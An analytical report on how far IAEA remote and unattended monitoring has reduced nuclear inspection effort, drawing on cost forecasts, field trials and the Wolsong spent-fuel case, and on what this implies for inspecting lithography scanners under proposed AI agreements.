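# How far remote monitoring reduces inspection effort: the nuclear record and what it implies for lithography scanners

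## How inspection effort is counted and what can reduce it

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has accepted these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Each state declares its uranium and plutonium, where it keeps them and what moves in and out. The agency then tests whether the declaration is correct and complete.

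Much of that testing needs people in the building. Inspectors count fuel assemblies, measure radiation, take samples, compare the operator's records with what is on site, and check the agency's seals and cameras for tampering. The IAEA counted 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations to keep track of in 2023. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* puts the number of inspectors at about 270 around 2020.

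The agency's duties have grown faster than its budget, and since the 1990s it has tried to make fewer or shorter trips by using unattended instruments, data links to Vienna, and inspections at random times in place of some scheduled ones. The results now matter outside the nuclear field because some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would send inspectors to chip factories, where they would face the same choice between travel and instruments.

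### Person-days, field days and office work

The basic unit is the person-day of inspection. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) repeats the legal definition of a person-day as a day on which one inspector has access to a facility at any time, for at most eight hours in total. A half-hour seal check therefore counts as one person-day, the same as a full shift. Three inspectors who work at a plant for two days use six person-days.

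This unit excludes travel. The agency separately counts calendar days in the field, which include days spent on inspection and other verification work, plus the associated travel and rest days. The total for 2023 was 14,302 calendar days.

Suppose two inspectors spend a day flying to a plant, two days working there and a day flying home. They use four person-days of inspection and eight days in the field, including travel. If a camera recording lets them finish the work in one day, the person-days fall by half, to two, but the field days fall only by a quarter, to six, and the flights cost the same. Cancelling the trip brings both counts to zero, but somebody in Vienna must still review the recording, and neither count includes those hours. A technician's trip to repair the camera also adds no person-days, because the agency classes it as a visit, not an inspection. A saving in person-days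 can therefore be real and still overstate what the agency saved. It can also understate the saving when a cancelled trip would have involved a long journey and a short inspection.

The size of any reduction also depends on the baseline. Safeguards agreements cap routine inspections in person-days, and the caps are generous. The limit for a reactor or a sealed store is 50 person-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, it is 30 × √L, where L is the largest of the plant's inventory, annual throughput and maximum potential annual production. L is measured in effective kilograms, which give more weight to material closer to weapons use. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 person-days a year, and the cap for these plants is never below 450. Most other plants have a limit of 100 + 0.4L.

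The agency uses two estimates below the cap, one for a plant that runs as designed and a usually lower one that allows for shutdowns in the coming year. Anyone reporting a saving can measure it from the cap, from either estimate, or from the days inspectors worked before the change, but only the last comparison shows a fall in work done.

### A reactor as an example

A light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, illustrates most of the terms. Fresh fuel goes into the core, stays there for a few years and then moves to a pond to cool. Every twelve to eighteen months the operator shuts the reactor down, replaces part of the fuel and lists every fuel assembly on the site. Inspectors then check the fuel against that list. This check is called the physical inventory verification, and the year's other safeguards work is scheduled around it.

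Before the reactor restarts, the agency can put a seal on the closed core and leave a camera pointed at the pond. The closed reactor vessel is an example of containment, a structure that prevents anyone from reaching the fuel unnoticed, and the camera provides surveillance. The seal shows whether someone has opened the core but cannot prevent it. Some seals are simple loops that an inspector must examine by hand or send to a laboratory, while others have a battery and a circuit that logs every opening and closing.

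All this equipment is meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that fuel already verified has not moved or changed. As long as the record is unbroken, inspectors do not need to measure the fuel again. The agency relies heavily on this record. If a reactor runs through a calendar year without refuelling, inspectors carry out the yearly inventory check with the core closed, accept the seal as evidence for the fuel inside, and verify that fuel when the operator next opens the core.

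The number of interim inspections between inventory checks depends on the timeliness goal, the target time within which the agency should detect a diversion. This goal is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates that a state with all the necessary plants ready would need one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The traditional goals, as the US Department of Energy lists them, are three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, one month for unirradiated plutonium, such as plutonium that a reprocessing plant has separated from spent fuel, and twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Fresh uranium fuel alone would justify one visit a year, but the spent fuel in the pond raises that to four, one to verify the inventory and three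 interim inspections, at which inspectors mainly check the seals and review the camera's recordings.

Inspectors also travel to carry out design information verification, in which they compare the plant itself with the design that the state submitted. They look, for instance, for a new opening through which fuel could be removed. They do this when the plant is new and periodically afterwards, until they have confirmed its decommissioning. A camera pointed at a fuel pond is of little help in this work because it doesn't show the rest of the building.

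### How each change could save a visit

Unattended monitoring means cameras, radiation detectors or electronic seals that record while no inspector is there. If the record shows that nobody has touched the fuel, inspectors can skip remeasuring it, which shortens the visit. Monitoring can save more effort when fuel is being moved, because a detector beside the route can register each item that passes without an inspector there to watch.

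The instruments alone cannot eliminate the trip to collect their recordings. They can also add work. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, the record has a gap that inspectors can fully resolve only by verifying the material itself, which may require an extra visit and a difficult measurement. For material that is hard to verify again, the agency normally applies two containment or surveillance measures at once, which lowers this risk but adds equipment to maintain.

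Remote monitoring combines unattended instruments with remote data transmission, which sends their recordings to headquarters or a regional office. If inspectors were travelling only to collect recordings and check that the equipment still worked, transmission makes the trip unnecessary. It also sends data on the condition of the instruments, so a technician can repair a failing camera before the gap in the recordings grows, and it lets inspectors plan their remaining visits. By 2023 the agency was monitoring 165 facilities this way. Staff must still review the recordings, though they do so in an office, and inspectors must still visit a facility when they have to measure something.

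Technical readiness is not enough either, because the state has to agree. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists states' hesitancy among the obstacles, along with data security, analysis, and reliable power and communications. In its glossary, the IAEA names reduced inspection effort as an advantage of both unattended monitoring and data links, but this describes the techniques' purpose and leaves open how much effort they have saved.

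Integrated safeguards begin with a judgement about the state as a whole and need no new instrument. Many states have signed an additional protocol, an agreement that obliges them to declare more of their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places. If the agency evaluates everything it knows about such a state and finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It may then apply a reduced mix of inspections. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 74 states for 2023.

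To make a weapon from spent fuel, a state must first separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. If the agency is confident that the state has no hidden reprocessing plant, a stolen fuel assembly is a less urgent danger, because the state would have to build a plant before it could use the fuel. The agency can therefore lengthen the timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to a year. At the reactor described above, this eliminates three of the four scheduled visits, along with their flights.

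This is the most direct way for a policy change to reduce inspectors' travel, but new work offsets part of the saving. Staff have to process the extra declarations, visit the additional places and write the evaluation of the state, and most of that work comes before any saving. The agency also reviews its conclusions every year, so the saving lasts only while the agency remains confident in them.

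If inspectors visited once a year on a predictable date, the state would know for most of the year that nobody was coming. Random interim inspections avoid this because the agency picks the facility and date by chance and gives only short notice, or none if the inspection is unannounced. A few of these inspections can be as effective as many scheduled ones, provided that the operator cannot conceal violations before the inspectors arrive.

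Mailbox declarations make surprise visits informative at plants where material moves every day. The operator of a fuel factory, for example, files each day's receipts, production and shipments in a secure electronic mailbox, committing to an account before learning whether inspectors will come. Inspectors who arrive on a random day compare the plant with that day's entry. In an invented case, an operator files false entries on 50 of 250 working days, and inspectors visit on five days drawn at random. If a visit on a false day always exposes the falsehood, the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 68%, even though inspectors are present on only 2% of working days. This calculation no longer holds if the operator can correct the entry after hearing of the visit, so the timing of the filing matters as much as its content. Unpredictable visits also add a burden, because inspectors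 must be close enough to reach the plant when a day is drawn.

These changes can eliminate some of the same inspections. Once a longer timeliness goal has removed the three interim inspections at a reactor, a data link can only shorten the remaining inspections or make random ones easier to plan. If a country adopts both changes within a few years, its total person-days may fall steeply, but the total alone will not show which change caused the drop.

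### Why inspect a scanner?

A scanner is the machine in a chip factory, or fab, that prints circuit patterns. It projects the image of a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the surface. A chip needs many patterned layers. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer detail, and the most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to Tom's Hardware, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners and one of three firms that can build advanced scanners of the older deep-ultraviolet type.

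*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that modern AI chips require EUV machines and that export controls have kept these machines out of China. It also reports that Chinese chipmakers are buying and repurposing older deep-ultraviolet immersion scanners, which expose the wafer through a thin film of water. An inspectorate that counted only EUV machines would miss these scanners.

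Several proposals for international AI agreements would limit or monitor the computing power used for the most capable systems, which requires some knowledge of how many AI chips exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a fab, or simply its floor area, to put an upper bound on the chips it can produce. This bound doesn't show how many chips the fab actually made, but inspectors could question a declaration that is above it or suspiciously far below it.

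*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) borrows more of the nuclear model. Its hypothetical scheme includes accountancy reports on cutting-edge chip-making machines, inspections to look for undeclared ones, and design information verification at fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines human inspectors with cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits.

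*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts lithography machines as AI chip manufacturing equipment. In notes to an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* names EUV machines among the inputs worth monitoring. It proposes stricter limits on equipment than on chips because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making them for many, and because a country might join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then leave.

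In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals and found fab inspection in only three. They consider secret production of frontier AI chips infeasible today because the fabs are too large and complex to hide. They expect tracking chipmaking equipment to become more useful if dangerous systems come to need less computing power.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of fabs and data centres as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Examining the machines could also disrupt production and expose trade secrets, a risk acknowledged in the 2023 scheme. Remote monitoring might relieve some of that burden, but the nuclear timetable does not apply to scanners. The interval between visits to a reactor depends on how fast a state could turn spent fuel into a weapon, whereas the interval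 for a scanner would depend on how many chips it could help to make before the next visit.

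## Early forecasts, field trials and cost studies

The idea of replacing inspectors' trips with data links is older than the equipment that made it practical. In the early 1980s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was developing RECOVER (Remote Continual Verification), a system to check remotely whether surveillance cameras and containment devices were still working. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed the project. GAO's *RECOVER* (1983) describes the benefits as uncertain because nobody had determined how the system would make inspections more efficient or by how much. The auditors also asked for better cost estimates. According to GAO, the US government later phased out RECOVER and replaced it with a broader remote verification project that was still at least two or three years from testing.

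### What the IAEA expected to save

In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared nuclear sites. The agency responded in December 1993 with Programme 93+2, a two-year effort to design safeguards that could find undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), the IAEA estimated that collecting and analysing 1,000 environmental samples a year to look for traces of hidden nuclear work would cost about $5.2 million, and that three specialists to run a new information system would add about $300,000. Member states had allowed the regular budget almost no real growth since 1985, so the agency hoped to pay for the additions by spending less on inspections of declared plants.

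It identified the greatest potential for savings in equipment that tracks nuclear material without an inspector there to operate or maintain it. The agency could reduce the visits that timeliness goals required either by using instruments and closer cooperation with national inspectorates to meet the same goals with fewer trips, or by relaxing the goals once it was confident that a state had no hidden reprocessing or enrichment plant.

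The 1995 report also includes an estimate from the Swedish and Finnish national authorities, who had tried the proposed approach in the field. They estimated that it would reduce their own total inspection effort by 20%. National inspectors often accompany IAEA inspectors, so they save time when the IAEA visits less often, but the 20% figure cannot be applied to the IAEA's person-days.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), an audit of the IAEA's plans, gives a more detailed forecast for remote monitoring. In 1995 the agency had considered 79 facilities in Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan, and expected remote monitoring to reduce inspection effort there by two-thirds and save $2.3 million a year. The equipment would cost about $6.25 million to install and $995,000 a year to run, for a net saving of about $1.3 million a year and a payback period of just under five years.

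That result depends heavily on the two-thirds reduction in effort. The table shows how the result changes if effort falls by less and the gross saving shrinks in proportion. The first row uses the agency's forecast, and the other two are illustrative calculations.

| Reduction in inspection effort | Gross saving per year | Saving after running costs | Years to recover installation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
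| Two-thirds (IAEA forecast) | $2.3 million | $1.3 million | 4.8 |
| One-half | $1.7 million | $0.7 million | 8.6 |
| One-third | $1.15 million | $0.16 million | 40 |

On the same assumption, effort would have to fall by about 29% just to cover the running costs.

The agency forecast a further saving of $2.9 million a year from unattended instruments at on-load reactors, which refuel while producing power and generally cost more to safeguard. Monitoring saves more of an inspector's time where fuel is being moved. Measuring equipment for eight sites would cost about $1.35 million to install and $202,000 a year to run. If those eight sites account for the whole $2.9 million, the equipment would pay for itself in about six months. A 2005 trial at Wolsong in South Korea tested this use of instruments.

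After running costs, the two forecasts total about $4 million a year, less than the expected cost of the environmental samples alone. In May 1996 the agency's Director General presented a wider calculation. The new system would cost $34 million over six years from 1997, or between $5.3 million and $6.5 million a year. From 1999 the agency would cut interim inspections at power reactors by two-thirds, and by 2002 the system would be cost-neutral.

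Cost neutrality here meant only that annual operating costs would return to their earlier level, adjusted for inflation. The agency would not recover what it had spent on introducing the system. The calculation left the timeliness goals for reactors unchanged, so the agency was counting on meeting them with fewer visits.

### Why GAO doubted the forecast

GAO found that the IAEA did not yet know how far the new measures would let it reduce inspections, partly for technical reasons. Equipment failures would use up some of the time saved, and the agency said it might also need short-notice inspections to check that nobody had tampered with the instruments.

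A more basic problem was that inspectors' salaries made up 58% of direct inspection costs in 1996, by GAO's calculation. One of the agency's safeguards directors told GAO that remote monitoring would cut the number of expensive site visits but might not reduce the number of inspectors by much, because the agency would need them to analyse the incoming data. If the salary bill stayed the same and every other cost fell by two-thirds, direct costs would fall by only 28%. The inspectors' freed time would still be valuable, since they could do other work, but it would not reduce spending.

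The equipment budget could also make the system look cheaper than it was. The agency had to replace 300 to 400 obsolete surveillance systems over five years before it could use remote monitoring widely. It relied on voluntary contributions for new equipment, including most of the components for remote monitoring. These contributions were $15.2 million in 1999 and $12.4 million in 2000, and the United States was the main donor. The regular budget could therefore stay level while donors paid for the instruments that were supposed to produce the savings.

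Governments disagreed about when to cut inspections. Canada's representative wanted the agency to start planning how to combine the old and new measures, so that it could eventually inspect power reactors less and concentrate on highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. US officials thought it unwise to give up interim inspections, which had proved effective, for untested measures.

GAO agreed with the US officials about the risk, but it wanted the agency to write a plan with costs, a timetable and criteria for deciding when a new measure could replace an old one. The officials worried that the agency's board would use such a plan to press for arbitrary deadlines. The head of the agency's safeguards department also had doubts, because he expected inspectors to apply the additional protocol case by case.

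The savings did not remove the pressure on the budget. *Strengthened Safeguards* (Goldschmidt, 2001) still listed cost neutrality among the IAEA's three main groups of challenges. A follow-up note by GAO from about the same time recorded the IAEA's estimate that it needed another $28 million in its regular budget to carry out all its safeguards duties. In 2004 member states agreed to the first increase in 20 years beyond adjustments for inflation and salaries. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), the increase was about $19 million, phased in over four years.

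Remote monitoring may still have saved money. The agency had more nuclear material to check and more duties than in 1995, and its costs might have risen further without the new equipment. But any savings were too small to pay for the strengthened system within the old budget.

### Trials in nine countries

The IAEA set up a Remote Monitoring Project in October 1996 to prepare the technique for general use by 2000. *The IAEA Remote Monitoring Project*, by Abedin-Zadeh, Giersch and colleagues, lists trials in the United States, Switzerland, South Africa, Japan, Canada, Sweden, Argentina, Finland and Germany. The project team also drafted a policy that allowed fewer inspections at facilities with remote monitoring, and worked out approaches for each type of facility. The agency hoped to be using remote monitoring at as many as 100 sites by the end of 2000.

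The United States was the main promoter of remote monitoring. Its Department of Energy installed demonstration systems in several countries, and the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, showed the technology to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix. *Remote monitoring safeguards for the 21st century*, an account of the event, lists lower costs through fewer inspections among the advantages, along with less radiation exposure for workers and less disturbance to plants.

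Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories were more cautious. Their paper, *Remote monitoring in international safeguards*, reports few operating problems at the sites equipped so far but says that significant technical and policy work remained before widespread use. It recommends relying on sensors and using them to trigger the cameras selectively, which reduces the number of pictures to send and review. It also says that monitoring across borders can work only if the countries involved cooperate.

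The IAEA's progress report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) describes the Swiss trial, in which two digital cameras and an electronic seal had been sending data to Vienna by satellite since mid-January that year. They monitored a room with a vault that held direct-use material, which a state could make into a weapon without first enriching or irradiating it.

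This was a favourable setting for cameras because the material seldom moved, so a correct record showed no activity on most days. Similar demonstrations were running in the United States and South Africa. All three had to provide authentication, which the IAEA needed as proof that the data came from its own instruments and had not been altered, and encryption, which the host state wanted so that outsiders could not read the data.

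Germany held its trial at Ahaus, a commercial dry store for spent fuel, as part of its support programme for the IAEA. The trial aimed to reduce routine inspections with systems that could combine digital cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors. Most importantly, authentic data had to reach Vienna without losses, and confidentiality again required encryption. The German team also worried about the reliability of the equipment, the large volume of image data and delays in sending pictures. As in the Swiss vault, fuel in a dry store stays in place for long periods, so the problems at Ahaus had more to do with the instruments and the data link than with tracking the fuel.

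Trials like these can establish that a system works, how often it fails and what it costs to install and run, but not that inspectors then made fewer visits. That depends on whether the agency changes its inspection rules for the facility, whether the state agrees, and whether inspectors have to come anyway for some other task. The IAEA intended to combine the new technology with surprise inspections so that it could visit less often, but confirming the saving would require counting inspection person-days before and after the change at a facility in normal operation.

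### The Finnish test of an internet link

The cost of sending data was an obstacle in the 1990s. Data usually travelled over a leased line between the facility and the IAEA, and telephone companies typically charged for these lines by distance. The internet looked cheaper because each site would need only a connection to the nearest service provider, but it had a poor reputation for security.

In *Secure Transfer of Surveillance Data over Internet Using Virtual Private Network Technology* (2001), Smartt, Martinez and colleagues tested whether encryption could solve this problem. From May to November 2000 they linked the IAEA in Vienna to an automatic air-sampling station in Helsinki, on the roof of the Finnish radiation and nuclear safety authority, STUK. Engineers had tried remote monitoring at the same station in 1998, using modems and telephone lines.

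The station had magnetic switches on two doors, an infrared motion sensor and switches to reveal tampering with the equipment. A camera took a picture every twelve hours and whenever the sampler's robotic arm interrupted a light beam. The data travelled through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts each packet, adds a code that reveals any alteration and sends the result inside a new packet that shows only the addresses of the VPN equipment at each end. The system changed its encryption keys every hour and its authentication keys every eight hours.

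The VPN hardware ran continuously during the test. Sandia staff checked the connection several times a week, and the IAEA had no trouble viewing the data. The team found no security problems and confirmed that the traffic was encrypted using a network sniffer, a tool that reads passing traffic.

This was a check that the protection was switched on, and the report describes no attempt to break in. It warns that an attacker who took control of a computer at one end could use the VPN to reach the other undetected. Partly for that reason, the IAEA viewed the data on a separate computer with a dial-up account and kept the link off its internal network.

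The system cost $26,573 to set up, of which $4,573 was for equipment and $22,000 for labour, including $10,000 to train two Sandia employees. STUK and the IAEA already had internet access, so the team counted the running cost as zero. The payback period is therefore the set-up cost divided by the monthly telephone bill that the internet link replaces.

A modem needed about one minute of connection time a day to transfer 250,000 bytes, and the calls cost $16.10 a month, so the new link would take 1,650 months, or more than 137 years, to pay for itself. At 25 million bytes a day, the connection time rose to about 101 minutes and the calls cost $1,610 a month, which cut the payback period to 16.5 months. According to the report's main text, the station's actual traffic was only 25 kilobytes a day, a tenth of the lower figure in the cost appendix, so the payback period would be even longer than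 1,650 months.

On the same figures, the link would recover its cost within five years only if it replaced about $443 a month in telephone charges, which corresponds to roughly 7 million bytes a day. A few door switches would never produce that much data, but cameras that took frequent pictures could. That threshold would be lower at a second site if the engineers did not need the same training again, and higher at a site that had to buy its own internet connection.

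<br>

The test compared the internet with a telephone line but did not compare either with an inspector's visit. A site with little data to send could keep its modem for $16 a month and still have remote monitoring. The station was also not a nuclear plant with scheduled inspections that the link could shorten, so the test provides a price for communications but no estimate of person-days saved.

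### An estimate for integrated safeguards

By 2001 the IAEA was also trying to save visits by relaxing its timeliness goals, the other method it had identified in 1995. It was designing integrated safeguards for each type of facility, starting with light-water reactors. *Integrated Safeguards: A Case to Go Beyond the Limits* (Xerri and Nackaerts, 2004) put the saving at about 5% of all person-days of inspection, and at about 20% for reactors and factories that make low-enriched uranium fuel. The agency had applied integrated safeguards only since 2001, so both figures were based on little operating experience.

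The 20% and 5% reductions have different denominators. Suppose the agency uses 10,000 person-days a year and spends 2,500 of them at reactors and low-enriched fuel factories. A 20% reduction there saves 500 person-days, which is 5% of the total. I chose the 25% share by dividing 5% by 20%, which assumes that effort elsewhere stayed the same. If the additional protocol created extra work for inspectors, and the 5% already allows for it, reactors and fuel factories would account for more than 25% of the total.

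Inspections could be cut less at plants that handle separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because a state could use these materials in a weapon without a hidden reprocessing or enrichment plant. The agency had set limits on how far it would reduce its traditional measures. Xerri and Nackaerts, whose paper's title refers to these limits, argued for going beyond them.

Their 20% is also far below the two-thirds in the 1990s forecasts, but the figures measure different things. The 1996 plan would have removed two-thirds of the interim inspections at reactors but kept the annual inventory check. In a hypothetical case, the inventory check at a reactor takes four person-days and each of three interim inspections takes one. Removing two interim inspections reduces the year's total from seven person-days to five, a saving of 29%.

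## Spent fuel transfers with instruments in place of standing inspectors

In the 1990s the IAEA expected unattended instruments to recover their cost fastest at on-load reactors. It later installed such instruments at the four on-load reactors at Wolsong in South Korea, to replace the inspectors who had watched every transfer of spent fuel out of the ponds. South Korean inspectors published person-day counts from before the change and a figure for the saving afterwards, so the forecasts can be compared with the results at Wolsong.

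The Wolsong reactors are CANDUs, a Canadian design that runs on small bundles of natural uranium. The operator replaces 16 to 24 bundles a day at each unit. Whitlock and Trask (2011), in *Operational Transparency*, attribute the high cost of safeguarding CANDUs to this daily movement and to the frequent transfers of used fuel into dry storage. A Wolsong pond holds about 38,000 bundles, and each unit has to clear about 5,000 a year to make room. The bundles cool for at least six years before they go into outdoor concrete silos. Moving a year's worth takes about three months and is called a transfer campaign.

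Inspectors used to stay for the whole transfer campaign, because fuel is hard to measure again once it is inside a welded silo. *New Approach for Safeguarding Spent Fuel Transfer to Dry Storage at OLR* (Na, Park and Shin, 2005) describes the routine. Inspectors watched workers load 60 fuel bundles into each basket, tested two of the bundles, and followed the basket to the welding station, onto a truck and into its silo. After the operator had filled a silo with nine baskets and welded it shut, the inspectors attached two seals and recorded the radiation profile along a tube in the silo wall. South Korea's national inspectors did all of this alongside them.

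Only unit 1 was transferring fuel in those years. IAEA inspectors spent 53, 91, 73 and 72 person-days on its campaigns from 2000 to 2003, an average of 72. National inspectors spent 54, 85, 75 and 89, an average of 76.

Later Korean papers put the IAEA's requirement at 60–80 person-days per unit, or 240–320 person-days a year if each of the four units runs one campaign a year. *New Unattended Monitoring of the Spent Fuel Transfer to the Dry Storage* (Park, Na and colleagues, 2005) forecast as many as 420 a year from 2006 if nothing changed. It also reported that stricter safety standards had made campaigns 50% longer, which would explain the difference, since 70 person-days increased by half is 105 per unit, or 420 for all four. For comparison, the IAEA spent 313 person-days at all South Korean facilities in 2003. It forecast that effort at CANDU facilities worldwide would rise from 1,000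 person-days in 2002 to 2,000 in 2008.

### From the pond to the silo

An empty basket sits on an underwater table next to trays of spent fuel, and workers load it by hand, one bundle at a time. Two underwater cameras film the loading from different sides so that a reviewer can count every bundle. Each bundle also passes a pair of gamma detectors, which confirm that it is radioactive and record which way it is moving. In the trial data published in *Korea-IAEA Unattended Safeguards Approach on the Spent Fuel Transfer to Dry Storage* (Park, Ahn and Shin, 2006), each of the twelve bundles from half a tray produced a separate signal.

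The gamma detectors cannot read the bundles' serial numbers. Inspectors used to check the numbers with an underwater camera, which South Korea had developed for the purpose, before workers closed the basket. *Application of National Safeguards Instruments for Spent Fuel Verifications* (Park, 2018) reports that the camera played a leading role until the IAEA installed its unattended system. Confirming each bundle's identity presumably now depends more on the declaration and on spot checks.

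Workers then put a lid on the basket and move it to a station where they dry it and weld it shut. Surveillance cameras in the pond area and an extension building monitor for any other movement of fuel. An Argonne National Laboratory report on very long-term storage describes a similar system at the Embalse reactor in Argentina that also has radiation detectors inside the welding cell. At Wolsong, the next radiation check comes when the basket enters the transport flask, a shielded container mounted on a truck.

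Two battery-powered neutron detectors on top of the flask record when a full basket enters and leaves, which accounts for its journey between the welding station and the silos. A camera on the truck provides a second record in case the detectors fail.

At the silo, two more gamma detectors hang at different heights in the tubes that inspectors use for the radiation profile. A basket being lowered passes the upper detector before the lower one. If someone lifted it out, the signals would come in the opposite order. The detectors stay in place until the operator has welded the silo's plug and the IAEA's seals are on. Two cameras overlook the area as a backup.

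The radiation profile is still needed at the end, because every later check is compared with it. *Low-Cost, Low-Power Sensors for Monitoring CANDU Reactor Waste in Dry Storage Silos* (Hayes, Whitaker and Maxey, 2005) describes repeat scans as the primary way to confirm that the fuel is still in a sealed silo. A campaign of 5,000 bundles fills about nine silos, so even if the instruments work perfectly, there are about nine sets of seals to attach and nine profiles to record.

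### Five years from first test to full use

The IAEA and South Korea first tested the enhanced monitoring in November 2002. In December 2004 South Korea agreed to an installation, and the IAEA equipped unit 2 the following month. From 7 March to 22 July 2005 the instruments ran while inspectors continued to watch the transfers as usual.

In September 2005 the two sides reviewed the sensitivity of the detectors, the quality of the data and the backup measures for equipment failure. They judged the system a valid substitute for the conventional method, but Park and colleagues report that the two sides wanted another trial at unit 2, this time with remote data transmission and no inspector present. Regular use began with that trial, and on 1 September 2006 the instruments replaced human surveillance at units 2 and 4.

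Unit 1 was the last to get the system, in early 2008, and all four units completed campaigns with it that year. *Spent Fuel Transfer to Dry Storage Using Unattended Monitoring System* (Park and Park, 2009) lists the work that remained. The flask detectors did not yet transmit their data, and other radiation detectors needed adjusting. The operator was also preparing a flask that could carry two baskets at once and building a new type of dry store, so the IAEA and South Korea had to discuss how to monitor both.

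### Declarations and short-notice inspections

The instruments record what moved, and the IAEA can compare that record with the mailbox declarations. *The Status of Korea-IAEA Enhanced Cooperation on the Spent Fuel Transfer* (Yeo, Na and Shin, 2006) sets out the schedule.

| Declaration | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Plan to start filling a new silo | Weekly, seven days ahead |
| Baskets to be transferred the next week | Every Thursday |
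| Plan to weld a silo shut | At least 48 hours ahead |
| Baskets loaded | Daily, within 24 hours of finishing |
| Silo welded shut | Within 24 hours of finishing |

A national inspector sends these documents to Vienna by secure email from an office at the plant. The IAEA's inspector, who stays in the nearby city of Gyeongju, reads them over an encrypted connection and reviews the monitoring data from the reactors. During the campaign, this inspector also inspects selected points along the route at short notice, and must be able to reach each one within two hours of notifying the operator.

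Each basket has a 20% chance of being selected for verification. A campaign of 5,000 bundles fills about 83 baskets, so the IAEA would select about 17 on average. It carried out 17 short-notice inspections at unit 2 and 16 at unit 4 in the autumn of 2006, which suggests about one visit per selected basket.

If an operator tampered with one basket, and inspecting that basket always exposed the tampering, random selection alone would give a 20% chance of detection. The chance would be 67% with five altered baskets and 89% with ten. Random selection alone would therefore protect a single basket poorly, but the cameras and detectors cover every basket. The visits mainly test whether the instruments and declarations are accurate.

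The two-hour limit was realistic. Min, Park and colleagues (2005), in *Development of Operator's Administrative Procedure for IAEA Unannounced Inspection*, timed three trial visits at Wolsong on 29 and 30 April 2005. A group of four needed 94 minutes to reach the spent fuel pond and 103 minutes to reach the dry store. One person alone reached the pond in 75 minutes. Issuing a radiation work permit took nearly 40 minutes each time, and body scans and urine samples took 22 minutes for four people and six for one. Inspectors could reach the transfer route, which lies outside the restricted area, in less than half an hour.

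The trials measured how quickly inspectors gained access but did not test what an operator could hide before they arrived. Two hours may be too short to put fuel back into a basket and weld it shut, but it is long enough to finish an undeclared movement and drive the truck away. The detectors on the flask and in the silo protect against that better than getting inspectors there sooner would.

Embalse relies less on data links. The monitoring data stay in sealed cabinets at the plant, and the operator sends a declaration every week. Every 45 days, inspectors come for an announced week to review the data and also make one unannounced inspection. If one inspector does all this and works five days in each announced week, 90 days require 12 person-days, fewer than the 16 or 17 short-notice inspections per unit in an 11-week campaign at Wolsong. The number of surprise visits matters more than the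 data link, so the link did not by itself give Wolsong a lighter schedule than Embalse. The link does let an inspector in Gyeongju notice a failed camera during the campaign, while at Embalse the next data review may be weeks away.

### What the IAEA saved

Two IAEA inspectors used to cover the campaigns at two reactors. From 1 September 2006 one inspector covered both. *The Experience of Cooperation with IAEA new approach for Spent Fuel Transfer* (Yeo, Jeon and Ahn, 2007) reports that the IAEA saved about 60 person-days at units 2 and 4 between 1 September and 1 December.

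At the usual 60–80 person-days per unit, two campaigns would have taken 120–160 person-days. Saving 60 reduces that by 38–50%, to 60–100 person-days. The saving also matches the change in staffing, since one inspector working five days a week for 12 weeks would account for 60 person-days.

The 2007 paper gives only the difference, not the totals before and after. Regular transfers began at unit 1 long before they did at the other units, so the comparison is probably with an estimate of what standing inspectors would have needed rather than with earlier campaigns at the same two reactors. If the other two units saved as much, all four would save about 120 person-days a year, but no published figure confirms this.

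The 33 short-notice inspections would account for 33 of the remaining person-days if each took one inspector one day. Some of the rest went to checking the underwater cameras and detectors, which an IAEA inspector had to do before each campaign. The instruments replaced continuous watching by inspectors, and most of the remaining effort went to work that the instruments required or could not do.

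Travel probably also fell by about half, but no further, because the remaining inspector had to stay within two hours of the plant for the whole campaign. A day spent reviewing data in Gyeongju does not count toward person-days of inspection, but the agency still pays for the inspector to be away from home.

### Who took on the remaining work

Yeo and colleagues write that there was "no benefit" for South Korea's national system, whose own inspections of the transfers had not changed. Its inspectors now also had to maintain the mailbox. They wrote the daily record of loaded baskets, checked the documents the operator prepared and sent everything to Vienna. The operator had extra work too, including moving the silo detectors and arranging access and radiation permits for IAEA inspectors.

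Two years later, it is less clear how national inspectors monitored the transfers. *The Experience of National Safeguards Inspections under the Integrated Safeguards in Korea* (Yeo, 2009) says in the text that they used human surveillance, but its table of national inspections lists the unattended system. The text is more likely to be right. The table is identical to the paper's table of IAEA inspections, and it gives a 20% yearly chance of a random interim inspection at each reactor, whereas the text says that national inspectors carry one out every year. Yeo or an editor may have pasted in the wrong table.

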